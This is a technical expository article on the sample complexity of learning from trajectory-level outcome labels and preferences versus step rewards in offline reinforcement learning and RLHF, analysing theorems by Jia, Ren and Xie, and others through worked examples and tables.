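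Chen and colleagues prove that SE-POPO needs on the order of d × R_max⁷ × log(class size)/ε² comparisons. At a range of 10, R_max⁷ is ten million, while κ² is 490 million. The theorem treats each response as a single action and requires the best policy to be not too far from the initial language model. It also assumes that preference probabilities are linear in d known features of the prompt and the two responses, though an appendix relaxes the linearity. Under these conditions, the theorem refutes the conjecture for online learning. It does not contradict the example with x, y and z, because there the learner cannot ask anyone to compare x with y.

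Chen and colleagues also tested the choice of opponent on a language model with 8 billion parameters, using a reward model in place of human judges. When both responses came from the latest policy, the win rate against the initial model rose from 87.0% after the second round to 91.2% after the third. When one response came from the initial model, it rose from 86.8% to 89.4%. In the same table, the average reward after the third round is higher when one response came from the initial model (−0.02 against −2.63), but the paper's text describes the opposite pattern. Its main results also list −0.02 for a model with a 91.3% win rate, so the two figures are probably swapped.

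## When is step-level coverage enough for trajectory feedback?

Jia and colleagues prove that step coverage is enough when a single Markov policy produced the records and the reward is additive. A learner that sees only each trajectory's total reward then needs at most poly(H) times as many trajectories as one that sees every step reward. Their bounds depend on C_step, not C_traj. They assume that the outcome label is the noiseless sum of the step rewards. Ren and Xie later proved a similar guarantee for noisy labels whose average is the true return.

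### Turning totals into step rewards

The method of Jia and colleagues converts one kind of dataset into the other. It starts with a class of candidate reward functions, each of which gives a number for every state-action pair, and splits the records in half. On the first half, it picks the candidate r̂ that minimises

sum over records of (r(τ) − R)²

where R is the recorded total and r(τ) is the candidate's total for the same trajectory. In the second half, it fills in r̂(s, a) as the reward for every recorded step. The result has the format of an ordinary dataset with step rewards, so any offline algorithm can run on it. Splitting the records keeps the errors in r̂ independent of the trajectories that this algorithm uses.

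The filled-in rewards can be wrong at every step without doing harm. In the first two-step task, for example, if r̂ is 0.1 too low for both actions at the first step and 0.1 too high for both at the second, the errors cancel in every trajectory's total reward, so every policy's value is still correct.

Theorem 1 of Jia and colleagues therefore bounds the error in a policy's value and makes no claim about individual step rewards. With high probability, the following holds for every policy π at once:

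|value of π under r̂ − true value of π| ≤ constant × H^1.5 × √(C_step × log(class size) / n)

Here C_step compares π with the logging policy, and returns lie between 0 and 1. Getting the error below ε takes on the order of H³ × C_step × log(class size)/ε² trajectories. If returns range from 0 to H instead, an error of ε corresponds to ε/H on the 0-to-1 scale, so H³ becomes H⁵.

### Why errors in different parts of a run cannot cancel

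Least squares makes the totals nearly right on trajectories like the recorded ones. The target's trajectories may look quite different, and errors that cancel in every recorded total could add up on them. Jia and colleagues exclude this with their Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma. Let f(s, a) be the error of r̂ on one step, and f(τ) the sum of these errors along a trajectory. For any target policy and any Markov logging policy,

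mean of f(τ)² under the target ≤ constant × H³ × C_step × mean of f(τ)² under the logging policy

To see why, cut a run at step h, when it is in state s. Let X be the total error before the cut and Y the total error after it. Because the logging policy is Markov, what happens after the cut does not depend on how the run reached s. X and Y are therefore independent among runs through s, which gives

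variance of X + Y = variance of X + variance of Y

Varying errors could cancel only if Y were low in exactly the runs where X is high, which is impossible because X and Y are independent. So if the total error is close to zero in nearly all runs through s, X and Y must each be nearly constant, with X close to some number c(s) and Y close to −c(s).

Such constant errors can remain. In the two-step example, X is −0.1 and Y is +0.1, whatever the actions. These errors do no harm, because they cancel on the target's runs too. The error accumulated before step h + 1 is the error accumulated before step h plus the error at step h, so

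f(s_h, a_h) ≈ c(s_{h+1}) − c(s_h)

Adding these up along a trajectory cancels every intermediate c, since each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the start and end values remain, and both are zero because no step comes before the first or after the last. The total error is therefore small on every trajectory whose steps all satisfy this relation, even if the whole trajectory never occurs in the data.

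The relation can fail at some "bad" steps. Logged runs that contain a bad step often have a large total error, so a good fit to the totals means that bad steps are rare in the data. The target policy takes any given step at most C_step times as often as the logging policy does. For example, if 0.01% of logged runs have a bad step at each of 20 steps, and C_step is 2, then at most 20 × 2 × 0.01% = 0.4% of the target policy's runs contain a bad step.

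The proof avoids an exponential factor here by adding up the risk over the 20 steps, whereas comparing whole trajectories multiplies the 20 ratios and gives 2^20. The sum over steps contributes one factor of H to the H³ in the lemma. The other two arise because small errors at good steps can accumulate over the whole run, and the lemma uses squared errors.

This argument requires only the logging policy to be Markov. The target policy can depend on earlier history because the argument uses only how often it takes each step.

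The polynomial is very loose in simple tasks. One example is a task with a single state, where the logging policy picks a or b with equal probability at each step and the target policy always plays a. For additive errors, a direct calculation shows that the mean squared error under the target is at most H + 1 times the error under the data.

| H | Largest possible ratio | Lemma without its constant, 2H³ | C_traj, 2^H |
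|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 2,000 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 16,000 | 1,048,576 |
| 40 | 41 | 128,000 | 1.1 trillion |
| 100 | 101 | 2 million | 1.3 × 10^30 |

The constant in the written proof is 7,425. With this constant, the lemma gives a better bound than C_traj in this task only when H is at least 29. The formula is a poor guide to how much data to collect for short runs, but it establishes that the growth with H is polynomial.

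### The version for comparisons

Theorem 4 of Jia and colleagues replaces the totals with Bradley-Terry preferences, and least squares with a maximum-likelihood fit. The same Markov logging policy produces both trajectories in each pair, independently. For any two policies π and π′, the average error in the score difference between a run of π and a run of π′ is then at most

constant × H^1.5 × V_max × exp(2·V_max) × √(C × log(class size) / n)

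where V_max is the highest possible return and C is the larger of the two policies' step coefficients.

The proof reuses the lemma by joining the two trajectories into one run of 2H steps. After the first trajectory, the run returns to the starting state and follows the second with its rewards negated, so the total reward is the difference between the two returns. Because the two trajectories are independent, a Markov policy can produce this run. The lemma therefore applies with 2H in place of H, which changes only the constant.

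The theorem improves the dependence on coverage, but its dependence on the range of scores is worse than FREEHAND's. The number of comparisons grows like exp(4·V_max), compared with exp(2·V_max) for FREEHAND. At V_max = 20, exp(4·V_max) is about 5.5 × 10^34. Jia and colleagues call the exponential dependence a fundamental characteristic of the Bradley-Terry model. The earlier example with responses x, y and z supports this claim for some fixed datasets, though the growth there was only like exp(V_max).

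Ren and Xie also prove a guarantee that depends on C_step for learning from preferences, and they too assume that one Markov policy produced both trajectories in each pair.

### Two datasets with the same step coverage

Theorem 4 appears to contradict Theorem 2 of Zhan and colleagues. Both concern Bradley-Terry comparisons, additive reward and data with a bounded C_step, but the loss goes to zero as comparisons accumulate under Theorem 4, while under Theorem 2 it can stay above a fixed level however many comparisons there are. Jia and colleagues cite Zhan and colleagues but do not discuss this lower bound, and the main text of Ren and Xie does not mention it. The reconciliation below is a calculation from the definitions and proofs of the two theorems, and neither paper contains it.

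The two-step construction with C = 2 meets every condition of Theorem 4 except the requirement that a Markov policy produced the trajectories. A reward class consisting of world 1 and world 2 contains the true reward. Each action makes up half of the records at each step, so C_step is at most 2 for every policy, including the best one. The two trajectories in a pair are independent draws from the same distribution.

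With one state, a Markov policy plays a with some probability p at the first step and, independently, with some probability q at the second. The records in Theorem 2 never contain aa or bb, so a Markov policy could produce them only if pq and (1 − p)(1 − q) were both 0. It would then have to play ab every time or ba every time, so no Markov policy can produce a mixture of the two.

A Markov policy can match the frequency of each action at each step by tossing a fair coin both times, so C_step is still 2. The two datasets differ in the error of a learner that mistakes one world for the other. This error is the return in world 1 minus the return in world 2.

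| Trajectory | Error | Share, fair coin at each step | Share, records in Theorem 2 | Share, target in world 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, then a | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| a, then b | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| b, then a | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| b, then b | −2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | | 2 | 0 | 4 |

With the coin-tossing policy, this mistake has a mean squared error of 2 under the data and 4 under the target. Any learner that makes it therefore fits the records badly and can detect it. With the records in Theorem 2, the mistake has zero error on the data, so the ratio that the lemma is supposed to bound is infinite.

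The problem comes from the covariance between the errors at the two steps. At each step the error is +1 for a and −1 for b, so its variance is 1 in both datasets. Under the coin-tossing policy, the two errors are independent, so the variance of their total is 1 + 1 = 2. In the records of Theorem 2, the second error is always the opposite of the first, so their covariance is −1 and the variance of the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

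With 50 comparisons between trajectories from the coin-tossing policy, a learner that picks the more probable world is wrong less than 0.3% of the time. With the records in Theorem 2, the same learner does no better than guessing, no matter how many comparisons it has.

Jia and colleagues say their result holds "under standard data coverage assumptions". That is too broad, because the records in Theorem 2 satisfy the usual assumption on step coverage. The Markov condition is easy to overlook because it enters through the definition of a policy and the independence step in their proof. In this example, step coverage is enough if a Markov policy collects the data, without the further assumption on rewards that Zhan and colleagues suggested.

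### When the records come from several policies

The condition can fail in ordinary datasets, because pooling runs from different Markov policies can produce a dataset that no single Markov policy could have generated. For example, one Markov policy might always play a and then b, while another always plays b and then a. Pooling equal numbers of runs from the two gives exactly the records in Theorem 2 with C = 2, and unequal numbers give the versions with larger C.

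For example, suppose one clinic gives every patient a drug in the first week and never in the second. Another clinic of the same size does the reverse, and patients recover equally well at both. The pooled records contain the drug half the time in each week. If the effects of the two weeks add up, the records show that the drug has the same effect in each week, but not whether it helps or harms. So they can't show whether giving it in both weeks is better than never giving it. Recording which clinic treated each patient doesn't help, because the two clinics would have equal outcomes whether the drug helps or harms.

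Pooling is harmless if one of the policies covers the target well enough by itself. Suppose a Markov policy with step coefficient C generated a share w of the pooled trajectories. The mean squared error over the whole pool is at least w times the mean squared error on that policy's trajectories. The lemma therefore holds for the pool with C/w in place of C_step, and the same substitution works for comparisons between trajectories drawn from the pool.

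Suppose a third clinic supplies 1% of the records and tosses a coin each week to decide whether a patient gets the drug. Then C/w is 2/0.01, or 200. Half of that clinic's patients, or 1 in 200 patients overall, receive the drug in both weeks or in neither. If each outcome were the exact total of the rewards in one of the two worlds, one such patient would be enough to tell whether the drug helps. A dataset of about 920 patients would have a 99% chance of including at least one. A small amount of independent variation therefore makes the data usable, though inefficient, when two perfectly complementary treatment rules alone would make them useless.

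A single decision-maker can cause the same problem by remembering earlier choices or by reacting to something missing from the recorded state. Suppose a logging policy starts with a or b at random and then switches to the other with probability s. C_step is 2 for every s, but the example's mean squared error under the data is 4(1 − s), so the target's error is 1/(1 − s) times the data's. That ratio is 2 when the policy switches half the time, 10 when it switches 90% of the time, and 100 at 99%.

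Including the earlier actions in the state always restores the Markov property. In the two-step task, the second step then has two possible states, one after a and one after b. The policy that switches 90% of the time is now Markov, because its choice depends only on the enlarged state. But the target always plays a after a, which happens in only 5% of the records, so C_step rises from 2 to 20. If the policy always switches, C_step becomes infinite and the guarantee becomes vacuous, as it should. The lemma therefore requires a state detailed enough to include everything the logging policy's choices depend on, but coarse enough for the data to cover the target's steps.

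### The remaining conditions

C_step can be large even with a Markov logging policy. Suppose playing b at any step sends the run to a permanent dead end, while the target plays a for 20 steps. A logging policy that chooses a or b with equal probability at each step takes the target's final step in one run out of 1,048,576, so C_step is as large as C_traj. Step coverage is better than trajectory coverage only when runs with different histories pass through the same states.

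The reward also has to be additive. In the earlier example, a person scored two-step trajectories 1 if they repeated an action and 0 otherwise. Even with unlimited data from the coin-tossing policy, the best additive fit gives every trajectory a score of 1/2, so a learner that relies on this fit has no reason to prefer aa, which the person scored 1, to ab, which the person scored 0.

The candidate class must also contain the true reward function. If the closest candidate still has a typical error of 0.01 on the recorded totals, the lemma's bound on the error in a policy's value is √(H³ × C_step) times as large, even without its constant. With H = 20 and C_step = 2, the bound is 1.26, which exceeds the highest possible return of 1. The true error may be far smaller. In the single-state task, the direct calculation limits it to about 0.046. But more data of the same kind would not remove this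 error.

The conversion to step rewards requires all-policy coverage, as methods that optimise against a single reward estimate usually do. Jia and colleagues bound the learner's loss by the error of the offline algorithm plus two errors in value, one for the best policy and one for the policy the algorithm chose. The requirement remains even if the offline algorithm is pessimistic, because it treats the filled-in rewards as correct and has no information about where they are unreliable.

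Their Appendix B removes this requirement by adapting ARMOR, an existing pessimistic algorithm. The adapted version works like FREEHAND, but each candidate is a complete model of the task, with its own transition probabilities and step rewards, and the algorithm fits these models to the recorded transitions and totals. The data now only needs to cover the best policy, and when returns lie between 0 and 1, the loss bound still has the form H³ × C_step.

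With step rewards between 0 and 1 and returns up to H, the requirement is on the order of H⁵ × C_step × log(class size)/ε² trajectories. Jia and colleagues count this as H³ times more than ARMOR needs when learning from step rewards. They suspect the lemma causes the gap and leave the exact power of H open. Ren and Xie reduce H⁵ to H⁴ with a different pessimistic method that also assumes coverage of the best policy alone.

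## What extra cost remains when rewards add up and every step is covered?

When reward is additive and a single Markov policy covers every step, trajectory feedback needs at most a power of H times as many samples as step rewards. Ren and Xie try to find that power for outcome labels. They prove that about H⁴ × C_step/ε² labelled trajectories are enough and that some problems need on the order of H⁴/ε². They compare this with a lower bound of H³/ε² for step rewards and conclude that having only one label per trajectory multiplies the number of samples needed by H. Their June 2026 version is a preprint that names no journal or conference, so the result is worth checking by direct calculation. The calculation confirms the H⁴, but the size of the gap depends on how noisy the labels are.

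### How OPAC learns from outcome labels

OPAC, short for outcome-based pessimistic actor-critic, starts with a policy that picks actions uniformly at random and improves it over K rounds. In each round it chooses a candidate reward function r and a critic f, which estimates the return still to come after each state-action pair. It picks the r and f that minimise

(how much better f rates the current policy's actions than the logged ones) + β × (Bellman error) + β × (label error)

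The label error is the mean squared difference between the recorded labels and the totals that r gives. The Bellman error measures how far the critic f's estimate at one step is from r's reward for that step plus f's average estimate at the next. The constant β sets the weight on these errors.

The first term makes the method pessimistic. If several choices of r and f fit the data about equally well, OPAC uses the one that makes the current policy look worst relative to the recorded behaviour. It then multiplies each action's probability by exp(f/η), which shifts the policy towards actions to which the critic f gives high values, with η controlling the size of the shift. At the end, OPAC picks one of the K policies at random and follows it for the whole run.

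Theorem 1 of Ren and Xie bounds the loss by a term of order H² × √(C_step/n), provided K is at least n. It requires the class of reward functions to contain the true one, and the class of critics to be rich enough to represent one step of the Bellman calculation for every candidate reward, including the wrong ones. The bound concerns the number of samples, not computing time, and assumes that the minimisation in each round is solved exactly.

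On the same reward scale, the bound of Jia and colleagues grows like H⁵. The improvement starts with a sharper inequality that Yuan and colleagues published in 2025. For a reward error f(τ) and a Markov logging policy,

(mean of f(τ) under the target)² ≤ H × C_step × mean of f(τ)² under the logging policy

This inequality has H where the earlier lemma had H³. It bounds only the average error under the target, which is enough because a policy's value depends only on the average. In the earlier single-state task with 20 steps, the inequality allows a ratio of 40, which is within a factor of two of the true maximum, 21.

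In the proof of Theorem 1, the H⁴ comes from estimating the critic and from comparing policies on a finite sample, neither of which uses the labels. Fitting the labels requires only H³ × C_step/ε² samples, again ignoring logarithms. The upper bound therefore gives no evidence that learning from outcome labels takes more samples than learning from step rewards, so that evidence has to come from the lower bound.

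### A chain with a hidden good action at every step

The lower bound uses a chain of H steps with one state and two actions at each step. The actions affect only the reward, so there are no transitions to learn. At every step, one action has an average reward of (1 + Δ)/2 and the other (1 − Δ)/2, and the learner isn't told which is which. The logging policy chooses each action with probability 1/2, so C_step is 2.

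The label is either 0 or H. It is H with probability equal to the trajectory's return divided by H, so its average equals the return, as the theory requires.

With H = 20 and Δ = 0.1, the good action at a step has an average reward of 0.55 and the bad one 0.45. Switching from the bad action to the good one at one step raises the average return by 0.1 and the chance of a label of 20 by half a percentage point, for example from 50% to 50.5%. If the learner instead saw a reward of 0 or 1 at that step, the same switch would raise the chance of a 1 from 45% to 55%.

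In the two-world argument, suppose the worlds differ only in which action is good at one step. The divergence between them is about 2Δ² (0.02 here) when we observe that step's reward, and about 2Δ²/H² (0.00005) when we observe only an outcome label. One label therefore carries 1/400 as much information about that step as its reward does.

Ren and Xie handle all H steps together with Fano's inequality, which extends the two-world argument to many worlds. They select at least exp(H/8) possible sequences of good actions, any two of which differ in at least H/8 places. To identify the right sequence among M candidates, a learner needs data whose total divergence is comparable to log M, which is at least H/8 here. Setting Δ = H/(16√n) keeps the total divergence at or below H/32, so the learner often gets a substantial share of the steps wrong. Each wrong step costs at least Δ/2, and the result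 is

worst expected loss ≥ H²/(1024√n)

This is Theorem 2, which applies when n is at least 64H² and H is large enough (at least 23 in the written proof). The constant is very small. At n = 64H², the formula gives a loss of H/8192, so with H = 40 the theorem covers only losses below 0.005 on a scale that runs to 40.

A step-by-step version of the two-world argument gives a better constant. In each pair of worlds that differ at one step, a policy's losses at that step sum to Δ. Averaging over all possible sequences of good actions and adding up the steps gives

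worst expected loss ≥ H × (Δ/4) × exp(−2nΔ²/H²)

The right-hand side is largest when Δ = H/(2√n), where it is about 0.076 × H²/√n. That is nearly 80 times the published bound.

A simple learner comes close to this limit. For each step, it picks whichever of the two actions has the higher average label over the runs that played it. By a normal approximation, its loss on the chain is at most about 0.17 × H²/√n. The number of trajectories needed on this chain is therefore between about 0.006 and 0.03 times H⁴/ε², so the H⁴ scaling is correct for labels this noisy.

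Ren and Xie make two further claims about tightness that need qualification. The first is that the lower bound matches the upper bound's dependence on C_step. Their chain has C_step = 2, so their proof doesn't cover larger values, but a small change to the chain extends it to them. In the modified chain, one action always has an average reward of 1/2, the other has (1 + Δ)/2 or (1 − Δ)/2, and the logging policy plays the uncertain action with probability 1/C. Only a fraction 1/C of the records then give information about a given step, so the number of records needed grows to order H⁴ × C/ε².

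The paper also describes the bounds as matching up to logarithmic factors. One omitted factor is the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions, which is at least H/8 in the lower-bound proof. Including it makes OPAC's guarantee on the chain at best of order H⁵/ε². The simple learner achieves H⁴ on the chain, but for general reward classes a factor of H remains between the proven bounds.

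### How much of the cost comes from label noise

The upper and lower bounds allow any label between 0 and H whose average is the trajectory's return. If H is 20 and a trajectory's return is 10, the label could be 0 half the time and 20 the other half. Its standard deviation would then be 10, the largest possible for a label between 0 and 20.

Such labels occur when the only record is success or failure. If a run succeeds with probability equal to its average step reward, recording 20 for success and 0 for failure produces exactly the labels in the proof. Essay markers are usually much more consistent, and few would give the same mediocre essay 0 out of 20 one day and 20 the next.

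Another natural label is the sum of noisy step rewards. Suppose each step reward on the chain is 0 or 1, decided by an independent coin toss, and the learner sees only the total. Most of the independent errors cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is about √20/2, or 2.2. The table gives the number of trajectories the simple learner needs, with each kind of feedback, to pick the right action at a given step about 98% of the time. For exact totals, the learner solves equations instead of comparing averages.

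| Feedback on the chain | Standard deviation of the noise | Trajectories needed, H = 20 and Δ = 0.1 | Growth for a loss of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward of 0 or 1 at every step | 0.5 per step | 400 | H²/ε² |
| Exact expected return | 0 | 21 | H, whatever ε is |
| Sum of the step rewards | 2.2 | 8,000 | H³/ε² |
| One label, 0 or 20 | 10 | 160,000 | H⁴/ε² |

The last column contains two more factors of H than the third because losses add up over the run. If the learner is wrong at many of the H steps, it can keep its total loss below ε only if each mistake adds around ε/H or less. It must therefore detect differences as small as ε/H, and detecting a difference Δ takes a number of records proportional to 1/Δ². This contributes a factor of H²/ε² to the number of records with any noisy feedback, including step rewards.

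The rest comes from the noise. If the noise in the label has standard deviation σ, the chain needs on the order of

n ≈ H² × σ²/ε²

trajectories, as long as σ is not close to zero. A label of 0 or H has σ = H/2 and needs H⁴/ε². The sum of independent step rewards has σ = √H/2 and needs H³/ε². If σ stays fixed as runs get longer, H²/ε² is enough, so one label per trajectory is then about as good as a reward at every step.

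The chain has 21 unknown numbers, namely the difference between the two actions at each of the 20 steps and one overall level. Without noise, each record gives one exact linear equation, so 21 random runs are almost always enough to solve for all of them. Jia and colleagues also assume noiseless labels, but their bound still contains 1/ε² because it covers large reward classes in which a limited number of records cannot determine every value.

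OPAC's guarantee doesn't improve when labels are cleaner. Theorem 1 gives the same number of trajectories whether each label is the exact total reward or only pass or fail. The proof allows noise of up to H in every label, and the terms that produce H⁴ don't depend on the labels. A sharper analysis might benefit from cleaner labels.

### Whether the gap is one factor of H

The H³ in the comparison comes from a lower bound for step rewards proved in *Policy Finetuning* (Xie, Jiang and colleagues, 2021). The full bound is of order H³ × S × min(C_step, A)/ε², where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The hard task used to prove it consists of many separate one-decision problems. In each problem, the logging policy narrows the best action to K possibilities, but the learner still has to gather evidence on all K.

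Establishing the gap requires an upper bound for step rewards on the same problems; a lower bound is not enough. The simple learner shows that about 0.03 × H²/ε² trajectories with step rewards are enough on the chain. Labels of 0 or H require at least 0.006 × H⁴/ε² trajectories. The gap on the chain is therefore a factor of H², not H, up to a constant.

The chain therefore cannot be the source of the H³ bound for step rewards, but a different kind of task can produce it. Suppose a run waits in one state and, at each of the first H/2 steps, has a 2/H chance of reaching a decision between two actions. One action is slightly more likely than the other to lead to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step. Otherwise, the run ends up in a state that gives no reward.

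Each of the H/2 decisions comes up in roughly one in H trajectories, so n trajectories contain about n/H examples of it. From those examples, a learner can detect differences in probability down to about √(H/n). A decision affects rewards for up to H steps, so missing a difference of that size loses about H × √(H/n) in reward. Getting the loss below ε therefore takes on the order of H³/ε² trajectories.

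Step rewards barely help in this task, because the recorded states already show whether each run reached the rewarded state, and the learner needs few outcome labels to identify that state. The task is hard because transitions are unpredictable, and it is equally hard with either kind of feedback.

The H³ and H⁴ bounds therefore reflect different difficulties. Ren and Xie rightly say that poor coverage and uncertain transitions cannot explain the H⁴ on their chain. Compressing H reward signals into one label, the cause they give, explains only part of it. Replacing independent step rewards with their sum raises the requirement on the chain from H² to H³. The further increase to H⁴ occurs only because the label is much noisier than that sum. If the labels were sums, the chain would need at most the H³/ε² that step rewards already need on the task with random decisions, so it would no longer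 show a gap between the two worst cases.

### What changes when people compare trajectories

For preferences, Ren and Xie keep OPAC and replace the label error with the standard log-likelihood loss for Bradley-Terry comparisons. Both trajectories in each pair also help to train the critic. Theorem 3 bounds the loss by something of order

√(1 + 1/α_C) × [H² × √(C_step/n) + √(c_C × H × C_step/n)]

They say the result keeps the leading term, H² × √(C_step/n), up to constants of the preference model. Those constants, α_C and c_C, depend on H and on γ, the multiplier that sets how sharply people distinguish between returns.

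The constant c_C grows roughly in proportion to γH. With γ = 1 and H = 20, it is about 94, so the second term in the brackets is much smaller than the first.

The other constant, α_C, matters far more. Like κ in FREEHAND's guarantee, it depends on the flattest part of the logistic curve, and 1/α_C is 2/γ² times the value of κ for a score range of γH. With γ = 1 and H = 20, 1/α_C is about 970 million. The required number of comparisons grows by this factor, which is smaller than the κ² for FREEHAND or the roughly κ⁴ for Jia and colleagues because the proof works directly with log-likelihoods and so divides by the slope only once.

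Lowering γ makes the judgements less sharp, which removes the exponential growth but leaves at least an extra factor of order H². The curve becomes less flat at its ends, but each comparison gives less information about small differences. The best compromise is a γ of about 2.4/H, which makes 1/α_C about 4.6 × H². The guarantee in Theorem 3 therefore grows at least as fast as H⁶ × C_step/ε² for every γ. It would grow as H⁴ only if α_C stayed fixed as H changed, which no γ allows for long runs.

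Some of this growth looks avoidable. The algorithm uses the same β for the Bellman error and the preference loss, so 1/α_C multiplies both the critic's error and the error from fitting preferences. With a separate weight for each, the same proof gives a sum instead of a product, and with γ near 2.4/H the requirement appears to return to order H⁴, up to logarithmic factors.

The paper has no lower bound for preferences, and its lower bound for outcome labels doesn't apply to them. On Ren and Xie's own chain, a comparison can be much more informative than a label of 0 or H, although they call preferences a weaker form of feedback than outcome labels. In half of the pairs, the two trajectories differ at a given step. With H = 20, Δ = 0.1 and γ = 1, the one with the good action there wins about 52.4% of the time, averaged over what happens at the other steps. A learner that counts these wins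 needs about 3,400 comparisons to be right about that step 98% of the time, compared with 160,000 labels of 0 or 20.

The reason is that the noise in a comparison depends on γ, not on the largest possible return. With γ = 1, people almost always prefer a run whose return is 5 higher, whether runs have 20 steps or 200, and the chain needs only on the order of H²/ε² comparisons when Δ is small. With γ = 1/H, people prefer a perfect run to a worthless one just 73% of the time, and the chain again needs on the order of H⁴/ε² comparisons.

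## What if a trajectory's score is not the sum of its steps?

The guarantees that rely on step coverage all assume additive reward, as does most practical work. According to *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), the standard formulation assumes that people tend to prefer the trajectory with the higher total reward, and most methods for learning from preferences follow it closely.

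Many judgements are not sums of step scores. A mathematician rejects a proof with one wrong line, however good the other 29 are. A reader judges an essay as a whole, and a paragraph that improves one essay may be redundant in another. Order can matter too. *RLAF* (2025) studies tasks whose subtasks an agent must complete in sequence. It generates preferences with a finite automaton, a simple machine that tracks the agent's progress through the sequence.

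A score can differ from total reward and still be additive. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) mentions two models of how people compare trajectories, one based on total reward and one based on regret. Regret is the sum over steps of how much each action loses compared with the best action in that state. The arguments for additive reward therefore still apply with these losses in place of rewards, but they fail for scores that can't be written as a sum over single steps.

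Ren and Xie describe such scores with a rule σ that combines the step rewards:

R(τ) = σ(r_1, …, r_H)

The learner knows σ but not the step rewards. It sees one label per trajectory, whose average is R(τ), and tries to maximise the expected score. The plain sum is one choice of σ. Another is the all-success score, which multiplies step rewards of 0 or 1, so a trajectory scores 1 only if every step succeeds. A policy's value is then its probability of finishing without a mistake. Ren and Xie argue that reward models for mathematical reasoning effectively use this rule when they require every step of a solution to be correct.

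### One correct sequence among a billion

Theorem 5 of Ren and Xie concerns all-success problems with deterministic transitions and C_step of at most 2. For any horizon H, every offline learner has, on some problem of this kind,

expected loss ≥ (1/4) × (1 − n × 2^(1−H))

Getting the loss below 1/8 therefore takes more than 2^(H−2) trajectories. At H = 30 that is about 268 million, and ten more steps would multiply it by 1,024.

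The proof reuses the chain from the lower bound for sums. Each step has a hidden correct action, and the logging policy chooses between the two actions by coin toss, so C_step is again 2. This time the correct action earns 1, the other earns 0, and the labels have no noise.

A logged run gets a label of 1 only if all H coin tosses pick the correct action. At H = 30 this happens about once in 1.07 billion runs, so in a dataset of a million runs there is a 99.9% chance that every label is 0. Each 0 rules out one of the 1.07 billion possible action sequences but doesn't show which of its actions were wrong.

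The bound comes from comparing two worlds with different correct sequences. The logged runs have the same distribution in both, and the labels differ only on those two sequences. The probability that n records contain neither sequence is at least 1 − n × 2^(1−H). When neither appears, the two worlds produce identical datasets, so the overlap is at least this probability.

To bound the losses, Ren and Xie take the action the learned policy plays most often at each step. This sequence of actions is wrong in at least one of the two worlds. In that world, the policy plays the correct action at some step with probability at most 1/2, so it fails at least half the time. The two losses therefore sum to at least 1/2, and the two-world argument gives a lower bound of a quarter of the overlap.

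The bound holds even for a learner that knows the answer is one of two given sequences, because the proof uses only two possible worlds. The data almost never include a run that would test either sequence.

The number of runs actually needed is higher than the theorem's figure. If all 2^H sequences are possible, a learner that has seen no success can only pick a sequence that hasn't failed yet. The smallest achievable worst-case loss after n runs is then about exp(−n/2^H). At H = 30, the loss is still 0.78 after 268 million runs, and reducing it to 1/8 takes about 2.2 billion runs.

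### Other labels on the same runs

With step rewards, a single run is enough. Each step has only two actions, so a reward of 1 means the chosen action is correct, and a reward of 0 means the other one is. The table also includes two kinds of label between these extremes.

| Label on each run | Runs needed for an expected loss below 1/8, H = 30 |
|---|---|
| Reward at every step | 1 |
| Number of correct steps | 30 are almost always enough |
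| Position of the first mistake | About 800 million |
| Pass or fail | About 2.2 billion |

The task is so hard because the scoring rule gives 29 correct steps the same score as none, not because each trajectory has only one label. If the label were the number of correct steps, there would still be one per trajectory, but it would be an exact sum over the steps, so the learner could solve for the correct actions as it did on the earlier chain.

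Marking the first mistake helps little. It identifies the correct actions up to and including that step, but none after it. To learn the last step, the learner needs a run whose first 29 actions were all correct. With a million runs, it would typically know the correct actions for about the first 21 steps and have roughly a 1 in 500 chance of guessing the other nine. So an annotator who stops at the first wrong line loses most of the benefit of step rewards on this task. In a real proof, the annotator may have to stop there, because later lines often depend on the mistake.

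Theorem 5 is about outcome labels, but using preferences instead would not help. Nearly every comparison would be between two failed runs, and under the Bradley-Terry model each would be preferred with probability 1/2. A set of n comparisons contains 2n runs, so the same proof applies with 2n in place of n.

### Why step coverage misses the difficulty

The logging policy is Markov and C_step is 2, which would be enough for efficient learning if the reward were additive. That result depends on single-step errors adding up to detectable errors in the total score. Suppose a learner mistakes the correct sequence for its exact opposite. If the score were the number of correct steps, the learner's mean squared error on the data would be 30 at H = 30. With the all-success score, the learner's predictions are wrong on only two of the 1.07 billion possible runs, so the mean squared error is about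 two in a billion, yet under the target policy the error is 1 on every run.

Trajectory coverage does reflect the problem. The target policy always produces the one correct run, which the logging policy produces with probability 2^−H, so C_traj is 2^H. The 2.2 billion runs needed at H = 30 are about 2.1 × C_traj. This agrees with the trajectory-coverage bounds of Zhan and colleagues, which don't assume additive scores.

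A larger state can make the score additive again. If the state included a flag for whether any step had failed so far, the all-success score would be a single reward at the last step, equal to 1 if the flag is clear and the last action is correct, and 0 otherwise. But nobody labelled the steps, so the data don't contain the flag. The learner would have to use the full list of earlier actions as its state, and C_step would then be 2^H as well. A learner that knew an automaton like the one in *RLAF* could instead work out the agent's progress from the recorded run and add only that to the state.

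### Two measures of lost information

Ren and Xie define two coefficients to find rules that allow efficient learning. One of them, the reward process coefficient, measures how well scores preserve differences in step rewards. It is unrelated to the κ from the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve.

κ_μ(σ) = max over r ≠ r′ of (sum over h of the mean of (r_h − r′_h)²) / (mean of (R(τ; r) − R(τ; r′))²)

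Here r and r′ are candidate reward functions, and the means are over the logged runs, whose distribution is μ. A large κ_μ(σ) means that two candidates can disagree strongly about the steps and still give almost the same scores. Among the candidates in Theorem 5, the pair with the largest ratio is a sequence and its opposite. For this pair, the numerator is H and the denominator is 2^(1−H), so κ_μ(σ) is H × 2^(H−1), or about 16 billion at H = 30. If the score is the plain sum, the denominator for this pair is also H, and κ_μ(σ) is 1 for this set of candidates.

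For larger reward classes, the plain sum can have an infinite κ_μ(σ), because two candidates can assign different rewards to the steps and still give every trajectory the same return, as in the first two-step example. Ren and Xie don't calculate the coefficient for sums. They point out that their inequality for additive errors gives the same bound as setting the coefficient to 1.

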